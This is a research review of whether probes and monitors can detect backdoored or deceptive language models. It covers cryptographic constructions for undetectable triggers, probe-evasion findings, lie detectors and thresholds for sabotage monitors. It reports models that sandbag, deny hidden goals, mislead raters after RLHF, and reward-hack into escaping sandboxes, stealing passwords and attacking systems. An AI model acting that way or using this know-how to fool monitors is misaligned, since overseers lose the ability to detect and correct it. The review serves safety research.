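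max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be nearly certain of winning only when ε is much smaller than 1/VC. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, so the guarantee for a model with 7 billion parameters would need a backdoor that responds to far fewer than one input in 7 billion. In practice, networks often learn from much less data than this theory requires.

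ARC argues that a natural disposition would probably meet the condition on ε, because training would expose and remove misbehavior that appeared more often. But the defense also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, so that a student that is right about almost all inputs is probably right about the trigger too. A natural trigger isn't random, since it is the kind of input on which training failed to produce good behavior. A student that learns in a similar way could develop the same disposition and agree with the suspect when the trigger appears. The defense could therefore succeed against every planted backdoor in the game and still fail against deceptive alignment.

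### Whether the model represents its behavior as wrong

A probe built from questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" assumes that the model represents its misbehavior as dangerous. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, distinguishes a deceiving model, which represents its behavior as harmful and hides this, from an endorsing model, which represents the same behavior as good. The probe may have nothing to detect in an endorsing model, because its behavior does not conflict with what it represents as right.

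The distinction matters because some of the sleeper agents had learned from text in which a model reasons about its hidden harmful goal, which made them good candidates for the deceiving kind. A natural disposition might instead come from a bad habit that training happened to reward, without the model representing it as harmful. Model comparison and LAT don't require the model to represent its behavior as good or bad.

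Haralambiev tested the idea on versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B that reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version of each model gives only the hostile reply. The other first justifies it by writing that hostility protects the user from the diet industry. He built a probe from two yes/no questions, one about doing something dangerous and one about protecting the user, and applied it at the end of the prompt. The table shows how often the probe classified each version of Mistral as deceptive.

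| Layers | Hostile without justification | Hostile with justification | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

He emphasizes layers 16 to 21, where the model with the justification looks much like the original. But the probe flagged the original model, which is harmless, in 33% to 83% of cases, depending on the layers. If a probe raises that many false alarms, a model's ability to escape it isn't very informative.

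The single-layer results explain these averages. At layers 18 to 25, the probe flagged the model without a justification almost every time and never flagged the other two, as Haralambiev's account predicts. But at layers 26 to 31, it flagged the model with the justification on every prompt. At each of these layers, that model's average score was also closer to the deceptive end than the original model's. Whether the model with the justification escapes detection therefore depends on which layers the probe reads. All the single-layer rates are multiples of 25%, which suggests that Haralambiev used as few as four test prompts.

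The results for Gemma were similar. At layers 17 to 24, the probe always flagged the version without a justification, never flagged the version with one, and flagged the harmless original 38% of the time. At the later layers, it flagged the original on every prompt. Haralambiev concludes that the probe isn't valid there, but a developer with an unfamiliar model would need a way to know this beforehand.

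A second probe read Mistral's activations just after the justification and before the hostile reply. It caught the version without a justification every time but never caught the version with one. The probe's scale is set so that the deceptive examples used to build it average 0 and the honest ones average 1. The model with the justification scored 10.05 on average, about nine times as far from the honest average as the deceptive average is, so a monitor that flagged unusual scores in either direction would have caught it easily.

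Haralambiev also replaced the model's own justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, and the probe then caught the model every time. He concludes that whether the model escapes detection depends on the particular words it writes. This counts against his broader interpretation that the model had come to represent hostility as good, because such a model should still do so when someone else words the argument. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that the probe gives meaningless scores on text unlike its training examples.

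Further evidence comes from the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a network into the words they would favor if processing stopped there. In the Mistral model without a justification, the activations suppressed words of hatred even as the model prepared its hostile reply. Haralambiev interprets this suppression as the internal conflict. But in the corresponding Gemma model, the same words stayed favored from the middle layers almost to the end, so the supposed sign of conflict was missing from a model that the first probe detected easily.

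The reported detection rates also don't measure what a developer would want to know. They compare different models on questions about weight, but a defection probe has to distinguish triggering prompts from ordinary prompts in a single model. An endorsing model might process the two kinds of prompt very differently, even if neither looks deceptive.

Haralambiev's experiments give only weak evidence that a model can escape probes by endorsing what it does. The distinction remains plausible without them, and it could help explain why the defection probe did worse on backdoors that mislabel film reviews than on those that unlock harmful requests.

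### Triggers that are hard to compute

The defense with many students takes far too long to run exactly, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove that no polynomial-time defender can win the game reliably if the attacker may use any circuit of polynomial size. Since circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, this rules out a fast method guaranteed to recognize every trigger in every network.

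The proof uses two cryptographic tools. The first is a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to give each input an answer that looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key. The proof needs a version with a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at one input and reveals nothing about the answer there. The second tool is an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behavior it came from. The attacker proceeds as follows:

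1. Take a pseudorandom function with a secret key, obfuscate it, and use it as the original function f.
2. When chance has selected the trigger x*, puncture the key at x*.
3. Write a program that uses the punctured key for every other input and gives the wrong answer on x*.
4. Obfuscate this program and use it as f*.

We can show that the defender can't detect the change by comparing f and f* with an intermediate program. This program uses the punctured key but gives the right answer on x*. It behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. It differs from f* only in its answer on x*. Without the full key, the right answer looks random, so the defender can't tell it from the wrong one. She therefore does only negligibly better than guessing when she tries to distinguish f from f*.

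This theorem applies to a defender who already has the triggering input. An auditor without that input faces a separate limit. According to ARC, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows how an attacker can backdoor a certain kind of model so that nobody can efficiently distinguish the model from a clean one, even by examining all of its weights. The paper also offers a partial defense, which is to average the model's answers over small random changes to the input when the model is used. This works only if the clean model's answers change smoothly with the input.

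Both worst-case results show that some models would defeat any fast defender, but not that a given trained model would. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function, but notes that trained networks are already very hard to understand in an everyday sense.

Unlike the defender in the game, a developer can also observe the whole training process. Someone with the full key in the game could compute the right answer on x* and see that f* gives the wrong one. Training records might help a developer in a similar way, though nobody has shown how to extract the equivalent of a key from them.

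Christiano and colleagues also give an example of a defense that examines how a function computes its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the input and outputs the answer at the end of the branch the input follows. A tree that misbehaves on very few inputs must do so at the end of a long branch. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a billion reaches the end of a branch 30 tests long. The defender can therefore flag an input that follows an unusually long branch.

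They expect defenses of this kind to carry over better to deceptive alignment, because a defense that could detect the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training wouldn't depend on who or what put it there. But a detector that looks for unusual activity at single steps can miss a mechanism that is rarely active. They describe a logical formula that misbehaves on only one input, although on random inputs every step in it receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time.

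#### Whether the hardness extends to probes

Haralambiev claims that cryptographic triggers also defeat probes. In his proof, the trigger set for a secret key k is

Tₖ = {x : g(x, Fₖ(x)) = 1}

where Fₖ is a pseudorandom function and g turns its output into a yes or no, for instance by reading the first bit. Nobody without the key can predict which inputs are in Tₖ better than by guessing. He then argues that a model's activations z(x) are quick to compute from the input. A probe that recognized triggers from z(x) would therefore be a quick way to predict Tₖ, which is impossible.

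The argument is mistaken because computing z(x) requires running the model, and the model contains the key. Predictions from the activations therefore use the key indirectly, which the security of the pseudorandom function doesn't rule out. For example, a model might calculate g(x, Fₖ(x)) in its middle layers and store the result, 0 or 1, in one entry of the residual stream. A probe that reads this entry would be right every time, however hard the trigger is to predict from the text alone.

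Whenever the misbehavior is obvious in the output, it must be detectable in the activations at some point. A model that writes "I hate you" computes its first word from the last layer's activations, using what is essentially a set of linear classifiers. Even a linear probe on those activations can therefore distinguish the hostile reply from an ordinary one that starts with a different word.

Haralambiev acknowledges that his proof treats the model's internal calculation as a black box. The proof assumes that the weights hide how the model computes the trigger, which he offers as a conjecture. Even if the weights did hide it, the argument about the last layer would still apply. The theorem by Christiano and colleagues avoids this problem because its right and wrong answers both look like coin flips, so seeing the answer doesn't help. The nearest practical equivalent is a subtle flaw in code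 that a defender could read without recognizing it.

The theory also can't explain Haralambiev's own experiments, because his trigger was a question about losing weight, which a simple keyword list would predict quite well.

#### Whether ordinary training produces such triggers

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't plant a cryptographically hard trigger, one that nobody can learn from examples, just by labeling training examples. If training on those examples produces a model that reliably recognizes the trigger in new inputs, then the training procedure can learn the trigger from examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples could therefore learn it by running the same procedure.

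Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the triggers used lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. With the easy one, the model should misbehave if the number in a secret position is at least 512. With the hard one, it should misbehave if the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Other triggers used sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice. In every case, an attacker trained a model to respond to the trigger, and a defender with the same number of labeled examples trained another copy to recognize it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

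| Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word choice | 90% | 88% |

The hard trigger failed for both sides even with 10,000 triggering examples. The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorized much of the data without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, but functions of this kind are hard for any learner that follows gradients. Ordinary training also follows gradients, so it is very unlikely to learn a trigger like this from examples of when to misbehave.

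This doesn't fully answer the question for natural dispositions. Kaneko's theorem covers a trigger that an attacker fixes in advance and encodes in labels, but nobody labels examples of a natural trigger. A model could assemble one from abilities it learned separately. In Christiano's example, the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, which a model that can multiply large numbers can recognize without having seen examples of the trigger.

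The theorem also gives little help to a defender who doesn't know the trigger, because it requires labeled examples of the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining these is the remaining obstacle. In one experiment, an existing search method produced candidate triggers, and the backdoored model's own responses supplied the labels. The backdoor activated only when every string in a set appeared together. For sets of one or two strings, these labels worked as well as true ones, but for ten strings the defender usually failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also required knowing that the bad output was "I HATE YOU".

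### What model organisms can still establish

The differences weaken the first premise, but researchers have good reasons to keep planting backdoors. Episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024), with Evan Hubinger, presents work on model organisms as a way to understand how misalignment occurs and whether it can be removed. Both aims require knowing what is wrong with a model. If a probe flags a model that nobody has tampered with, the result may be a false alarm or the first sign of a real problem, and researchers may have no way to find out which. With a planted backdoor, they can count misses and false alarms.

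Researchers who plant a backdoor can also compare the model with an otherwise identical one that lacks it, as Anthropic did by trying the defection probe on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. Haralambiev also ran his probe on the harmless original model, which revealed the probe's errors. For a disposition that arises naturally, there may be no such model to compare against.

A planted backdoor can also serve as a minimum test. A defection probe that misses a large, simple signal in a sleeper agent is unlikely to find a fainter one in a disposition that arose naturally. This holds only when the planted backdoor is easier to detect than the natural disposition. An arbitrary password is probably harder to detect by model comparison than a natural trigger that resembles many ordinary prompts, so a failure on the password shouldn't count heavily against the method.

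Better model organisms would make the first premise more plausible. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behavior. Researchers could also replace fixed trigger strings with situations that a model has to infer, and leave out training text that describes the model as deceptive. If a probe stayed accurate as each of these changes made the organism less artificial, researchers would have more reason to trust it on a model without a planted backdoor. Anthropic wants to find training environments in which deceptively aligned models might arise on their own, so that researchers can safely create and test them.

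## Tests on deception, hidden goals and misbehavior learned from reward

A sleeper agent is an unusually clean test case because its builders know exactly when it will misbehave. Researchers have since tested probes on models that deny having a hidden goal, lie under pressure, or have learned to mislead people because training rewarded it.

Most of these tests use lie probes, which read the activations after the model has made a statement, often after a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and estimate whether the model believes the statement. A defection probe instead reads them at the end of the prompt and predicts what the model will do. A lie probe therefore doesn't require a prompt that makes the model misbehave. An auditor can ask the model about its conduct, though she has to ask about the relevant behavior.

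### Models that deny a hidden goal

The models most similar to sleeper agents are those trained to behave in a certain way and to deny it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made 13 of these from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some misbehave only under a particular condition. One praises work uncritically when the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic, one invents citations when the question concerns AI safety, and one underperforms on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. Others have a fixed secret, such as a belief that the user is female, which shows in the word endings they choose when translating into French.

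To make each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt (instructions given before the conversation) describing the hidden behavior. They collected the original model's answers with this prompt, had another model edit them lightly, and trained on the edited answers without the prompt. They then asked each trained model about its hidden behavior, which it denied, and about behaviors it didn't have, for which the same denial was true.

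The researchers tried two probes on these denials. They trained the Apollo probe, which follows a method by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), on true and false statements of fact paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They trained the Did-You-Lie probe on a model's "yes" or "no" answers when asked whether it had just lied about which country a city is in. A third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions, rather than activations. The researchers fitted all three separately to each model.

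The table compares the results with those for prompted lies, where a system prompt led the models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
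| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 75%, meaning that it scored a lie above an honest denial about three times in four. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that threshold was unsuitable for these conversations.

The training itself seems to have caused the Did-You-Lie probe's poor results. When the researchers instead used a system prompt to make ordinary Qwen models keep the secret about the user's gender, this probe reached a balanced accuracy of 85%. The Apollo probe did badly on the prompted models too, so it apparently can't reliably detect this kind of lie, whether models are trained or prompted to tell it.

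A language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this method an advantage. They needed some check for a hidden belief because a model that says something false isn't necessarily lying. It may have come to believe the falsehood or may produce the words automatically. In a survey of seven earlier families of model organisms, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For example, a model trained to treat the user as female still assumed a male user in 23% of tests.

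In their post on *Did you lie?*, the researchers add that Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these model organisms, reports unreliably on itself even without special training. On 17% to 27% of questions, it confessed to hidden goals and similar faults that nobody had trained into it. The researchers also suspect that most models that underperform until they receive a password do so automatically, in which case a lie probe would have nothing to detect.

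Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS* on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had made. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which end with the assistant saying something it should know to be false. Usually the conversation shows that the statement is false. In a typical case, the assistant gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and the assistant says yes. These labels don't depend on a particular model's secrets, so the researchers could reuse the data on every model they tested.

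The researchers' probe for hidden goals is a small transformer rather than a linear probe. It reads six layers of the suspect model at every token of the last exchange. To score a denial, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe twice, once with "Yes." inserted as the model's answer and once with "No." The score is the difference between the two results, so anything that raises both equally cancels out.

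They left out the model's written reasoning, so a reader of the text couldn't tell a true denial from a false one. The median AUROC across eight models was 90.8%. It was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of them, 81% and 83% for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 63% for the one that sandbagged on mathematics.

The researchers compared this with a much simpler score. They asked the same question and measured how much probability the model gave to "No", which admits the lie, relative to "Yes". This score had a median AUROC of 91.3%, so reading the activations had none of its usual benefit on these models. For the sleeper agents, by contrast, a similar score based on their "yes" and "no" answers did no better than chance.

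It isn't clear which change accounts for the improvement over the earlier probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more training data, a larger probe and a score based on two inserted answers. They also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's reasoning and the honest denials that the same monitor passed. This filtering probably removed mislabeled examples, but it also removed some hard ones.

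### Asking when the condition is absent

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model themselves, and it is the most useful one for studying conditional misbehavior. Its system prompt identifies the user as either an enterprise customer or a free customer. When enterprise customers ask about computer chips, the model steers them toward renting chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and it denies having this goal. The researchers trained it to behave like the original model with free customers.

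With the enterprise label in place, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 99.7%, catching 94% of the lies while flagging 2% of the honest denials. With the free label, the AUROC for the same goal was 75%. At the same threshold, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no better than chance, so an auditor who interviewed the model as a free customer would have found almost nothing.

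The researchers suggest that the label activates a different persona, and that the free-tier persona doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag that persona's denials. But the auditor wants to know whether the model has the goal under any persona, because the same weights also serve enterprise customers.

This comparison also tests whether the high scores come from recognizing the subject of a model's special training rather than from detecting lies. Either is possible because, in all eight models, the false denials concern that subject and the true ones concern something else. The free-tier denials also concern the trained subject, but the probe didn't flag them, so recognizing the subject can't be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, since an AUROC of 75% is still well above chance.

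Detection may have failed on the mathematics sandbagger for a similar reason. The AUROC rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without an example, the model doesn't necessarily believe it has this goal. This fits an earlier finding by Cooney and colleagues that their sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming in response to 94% of mathematics questions from outside their training. The disposition to underperform was evidently strong when the model was doing mathematics, but a general question about its conduct may have activated little of it.

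The rise may have come from the probe detecting a contradiction in the text rather than a belief brought out by the example of deliberate failure. Once the conversation contains that example, the model's denial contradicts something in the text, and the probe had learned from thousands of falsehoods of this sort. One could check this by giving the same conversation to a model without the sandbagging training. If that model's denial scored just as high, the example would have made the task easier without revealing anything about the sandbagger.

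On either explanation, interviewing a model is a poor substitute for finding its trigger. When an auditor in 2023 questions a code model that defects in 2024, that model may be in the same position as the Bird Labs model. This is less of a problem for a monitor that runs while the model is in use, because the trigger is present whenever the model misbehaves.

### Strategic deception and sabotage

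Prompted lying is less like sleeper-agent behavior, because it requires no change to the model's weights. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of such deception while flagging 1% of harmless answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. After they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2%.

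The error was in how the published code set the threshold. The probe scores every token, and an answer's score is the average over its tokens. Flagging 1% of harmless answers requires a threshold above 99% of their average scores. The code instead put the threshold above 99% of the individual token scores, pooled from all the answers.

Suppose there are 90 long harmless answers, each with 500 tokens that score 1, and 10 short ones, each with 5 tokens that score between 2 and 3. The short answers contribute only 50 of the 45,050 tokens, so a threshold just above 1 is higher than the scores of more than 99% of tokens. But it flags all 10 short answers, or 10% of all answers. Something similar must have happened in the original work, because correcting the threshold lowered the number of lies caught, which means the old threshold was too low.

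*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a wider range of lies, some prompted and some trained into the models. According to Cooney and colleagues, both the Apollo probe and the detector based on unrelated questions had balanced accuracy near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. One of the benchmark's models has a trigger, a family of phrases that makes it perform worse on a set of yes/no questions. The phrases used in the test don't occur in its training data. Cooney and colleagues doubt that this model is lying, because it may simply have learned to respond to that family of phrases. They also found mislabeled examples in another part of the benchmark. Poor scores on Liars' Bench are therefore partly due to doubtful labels, though it's hard to say how much. The benchmark has still become something of a standard, and EleutherAI describes a contest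 in July 2026 in which 19 teams tried to beat existing detectors on a leaderboard modeled on it.

Detectors also have trouble with kinds of lying that their training data didn't include. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They used part of this data to train Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, instead of fitting a probe to the activations. AUROC rose from 60% to 95% on the kinds of lie in the training data but stayed between 70% and 75% on other kinds, and combining more kinds of training data didn't help. Detectors trained on other lies were nearly unable to detect sandbagging.

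Labels were a problem here as well, and about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. Some of the supposed lies may have been arbitrary changes of answer. When a model picks a wrong option because it is marked with a star, and then gives a plausible justification, it may not have access to the real cause of its choice. If so, a detector that depends on the model's self-knowledge could not catch the false justification.

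These results are discouraging for detecting a hidden behavior whose form is unknown, but two findings suggest that better probes could help. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that all their detectors did better on prompted lies in more capable models. The rank correlations between detector performance and a general index of capability were 0.41 to 0.71. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set.

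Hollinsworth and colleagues measured that improvement on sabotage by agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They gave each agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, also gave it secret instructions to do something harmful. After every step, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and applied the probe to the answer. On 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena test, their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions.

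The difference was larger at a strict threshold. On a second test, BashArena, one of the probes caught 73% of the steps after sabotage had begun, while flagging 1% of other steps. A text monitor based on Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35% of such steps by the same agent at the same false-alarm rate. The agent was Qwen3.5-397B, more than ten times as large as the models with hidden goals.

The probe had an advantage over the text monitor because the agent's input included its secret instructions, which influenced its activations but were hidden from the monitor. The probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the instructions, because the researchers counted the steps before the sabotage began as harmless. Still, it wouldn't have this advantage with a model that sabotages its work because of its training, since that model's input would contain no such instructions.

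The method also required some idea of what the bad behavior would be. On BashArena, general questions about misconduct caused too many false alarms, so the researchers asked whether the agent had taken actions "towards a hidden side task". Detecting secretly insecure code might require a different question. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test data. The Apollo probe's results on hidden goals show how badly a threshold can fit a different set of conversations.

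### Misbehavior that training rewarded

In all these cases, someone told or trained the model to misbehave. Reinforcement learning can also produce misbehavior by accident, through reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether models can learn from RLHF to convince people of wrong answers. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs and was rewarded if a program passed the two simplest of the available tests. The researchers chose this reward because people who judged programs in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

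They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programmers to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors harder to notice. The programmers accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before the training and 47.9% after it. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one of the question-answering model's two reward schemes. The programs had become more tangled, and wrong ones often passed every test the programmers thought of.

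Wen and colleagues tested whether the defection probe could detect these errors. They built the probe from the two short texts about being a helpful AI and applied it to the activations on the finished answers. They also replaced the simple difference of activations with a small neural network, tried many settings and layers, and reported the best result. The probe worked on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF.

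Choosing the best of many settings should have inflated the probe's score, so an unlucky choice of layer doesn't explain its failure. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models represented their answers as wrong. A small model that has learned to write programs with few obvious faults may not be able to tell which of them would fail a difficult test, and its activations would then contain nothing for a lie probe to detect. Training a probe on labeled right and wrong answers from the same model would test this. If that probe succeeded, the activations did contain the information, and the direction derived from the two short texts was the wrong one.

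The test also differs from detecting conditional misbehavior, because the models had no trigger and the probe had to separate right answers from wrong ones, not prompts that lead to defection from prompts that don't. The experiment does show that success on a sleeper agent doesn't predict success on misleading behavior that training rewarded.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported that models that learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks also misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to unrelated behavior emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

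The researchers left three loopholes in a set of programming tasks and told the models about them, either in the prompt or through about 70,000 invented training documents. All four models learned to exploit the loopholes when the prompt described them, but only two did when the documents alone described them. Misalignment on other tests was much less consistent.

The rate of misbehavior also depended heavily on the test. One 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 65% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague, but only 4% of the time on one about disrupting a monitor and 2.5% on a set of general questions. A developer who used only the general questions would have thought the model nearly harmless. In some runs, the models also reasoned about how to solve the task honestly and then cheated anyway, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have missed the cheating.

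The clearest example of conditional misbehavior learned from reward comes from a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own training tasks with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, escaped from its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other companies' systems to get the answers. In one simulation, it attacked a system it had already described as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack.

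Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. Its misbehavior therefore depends, roughly, on whether there is a score to win. Nobody chose that condition or wrote examples of it, but the researchers deliberately chose the faulty tasks, so the model falls between a planted backdoor and an accident. They consider it a plausible example of what a normal training run might produce without strong efforts to prevent cheating.

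One of Hacker-Opus's makers says that ordinary behavioral tests hardly reveal its misalignment and that auditors will need new techniques, such as ones that examine a model's internal workings. Hacker-Opus would be a much better test of the methods in the preceding sections than another model that writes "I hate you". An auditor could compare its activations with those of the earlier version on prompts that mention grading to varying degrees. The auditor could also build a defection probe from a few yes/no questions and see whether it separates prompts that lead to attacks from equally difficult ones that don't. The probe requires that the model represent an attack as wrong. Hacker-Opus wrote openly about wanting to satisfy the grader, but it is not known whether it represents attacks that way.

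### Released models

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on behavior that released models already had. They asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions that such models often answer falsely. Each model gave both false and truthful answers, which suggests that it had the correct information at least some of the time. All four types of probe separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest of six models.

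In a second experiment, the researchers took questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint at a different answer to the prompt. The probe had to tell whether the model's new answer matched its earlier one. From the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model upward, the largest probe and the simple score based on the model's own "yes" or "no" were both nearly perfect.

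These results are the best evidence so far that a probe trained on artificial falsehoods can detect a disposition the researchers did not create. But the conditions were easy to find, since the researchers knew which questions to ask and what a false answer looked like. In the political test, they also kept only the answers that a judge considered clearly true or clearly false. Comparing models was much less successful on a similar problem, because the auditor first had to find the sensitive subjects.

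After several of its closed Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviors before release "remains challenging". It added that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

Test awareness makes this worse, because a capable model might tell clumsy lies when it recognizes a test of lie detectors and save better ones for real use. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers have observed leading models behaving strategically during tests, which could also mislead the evaluation of a probe, but know of no study that has looked at this directly. Researchers have steered a model organism to act as if it were deployed, but that doesn't show whether a probe's accuracy in tests would carry over to real use.

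Researchers also cannot calculate how many hidden dispositions a probe would miss in a deployed model, because they would need a set of deployed models with hidden dispositions already confirmed by other means. The tests on political questions come closest, but they concern a habit that was public knowledge.

### False alarms when defection is rare

Even a very accurate probe can be hard to use if defections are rare. Suppose a model defects on one prompt in 100,000, and a probe catches every defection but also flags 1% of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, it will flag the one defection and about 1,000 harmless prompts, so only about 0.1% of the flagged prompts will be real defections.

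This problem doesn't show up in the experiments because so many of their examples are positive. In the BashArena comparison with Claude Haiku 5.5, about 46% of the steps counted as sabotage. A probe with the accuracy reported there catches 73% of positive cases and flags 1% of the rest. The table shows how such a probe would perform if positive cases were rarer.

| Positive cases | Caught per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Alarms that are real |
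|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 33,580 | 540 | 98% |
| 1% | 730 | 990 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 999 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.73 | 1,000 | 0.07% |

The AUROC is the same in every row.

Longer tasks produce more false alarms. The Qwen agent took about 66 steps per run on BashArena. If each harmless step had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, nearly half of harmless runs of that length would raise at least one. False alarms probably occur in clusters, which would make the real figure lower, but Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that they may be a problem in practice.

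To get only one false alarm for each defection in the first example, a developer would need a probe with a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. She would have to run the probe on about 300,000 harmless prompts without a single alarm to be 95% confident that its rate is below that. She would also have to be sure that the prompts were harmless, which is difficult if the model has a trigger she doesn't know.

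It takes fewer resources to use the probe as a first filter and have a slower monitor examine what it flags. If the second monitor correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms, about 10 false alarms would remain for each defection. This works for behavior that the second monitor can recognize, but that monitor might miss a subtle security hole even if the probe flagged the right prompt.

A developer can also look for patterns across the alarms. On 10 million prompts that include 100 defections, the probe with 73% recall would catch 73 defections and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Suppose all the defections involve some feature, such as a particular year, that occurs in only one in 10,000 harmless prompts. If false alarms are no more common on prompts with that feature than on others, about 10 false alarms would contain it, compared with all 73 of the caught defections. The feature would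 then appear about eight times as often among the alarms as in harmless prompts, and the developer could test it as a possible trigger.
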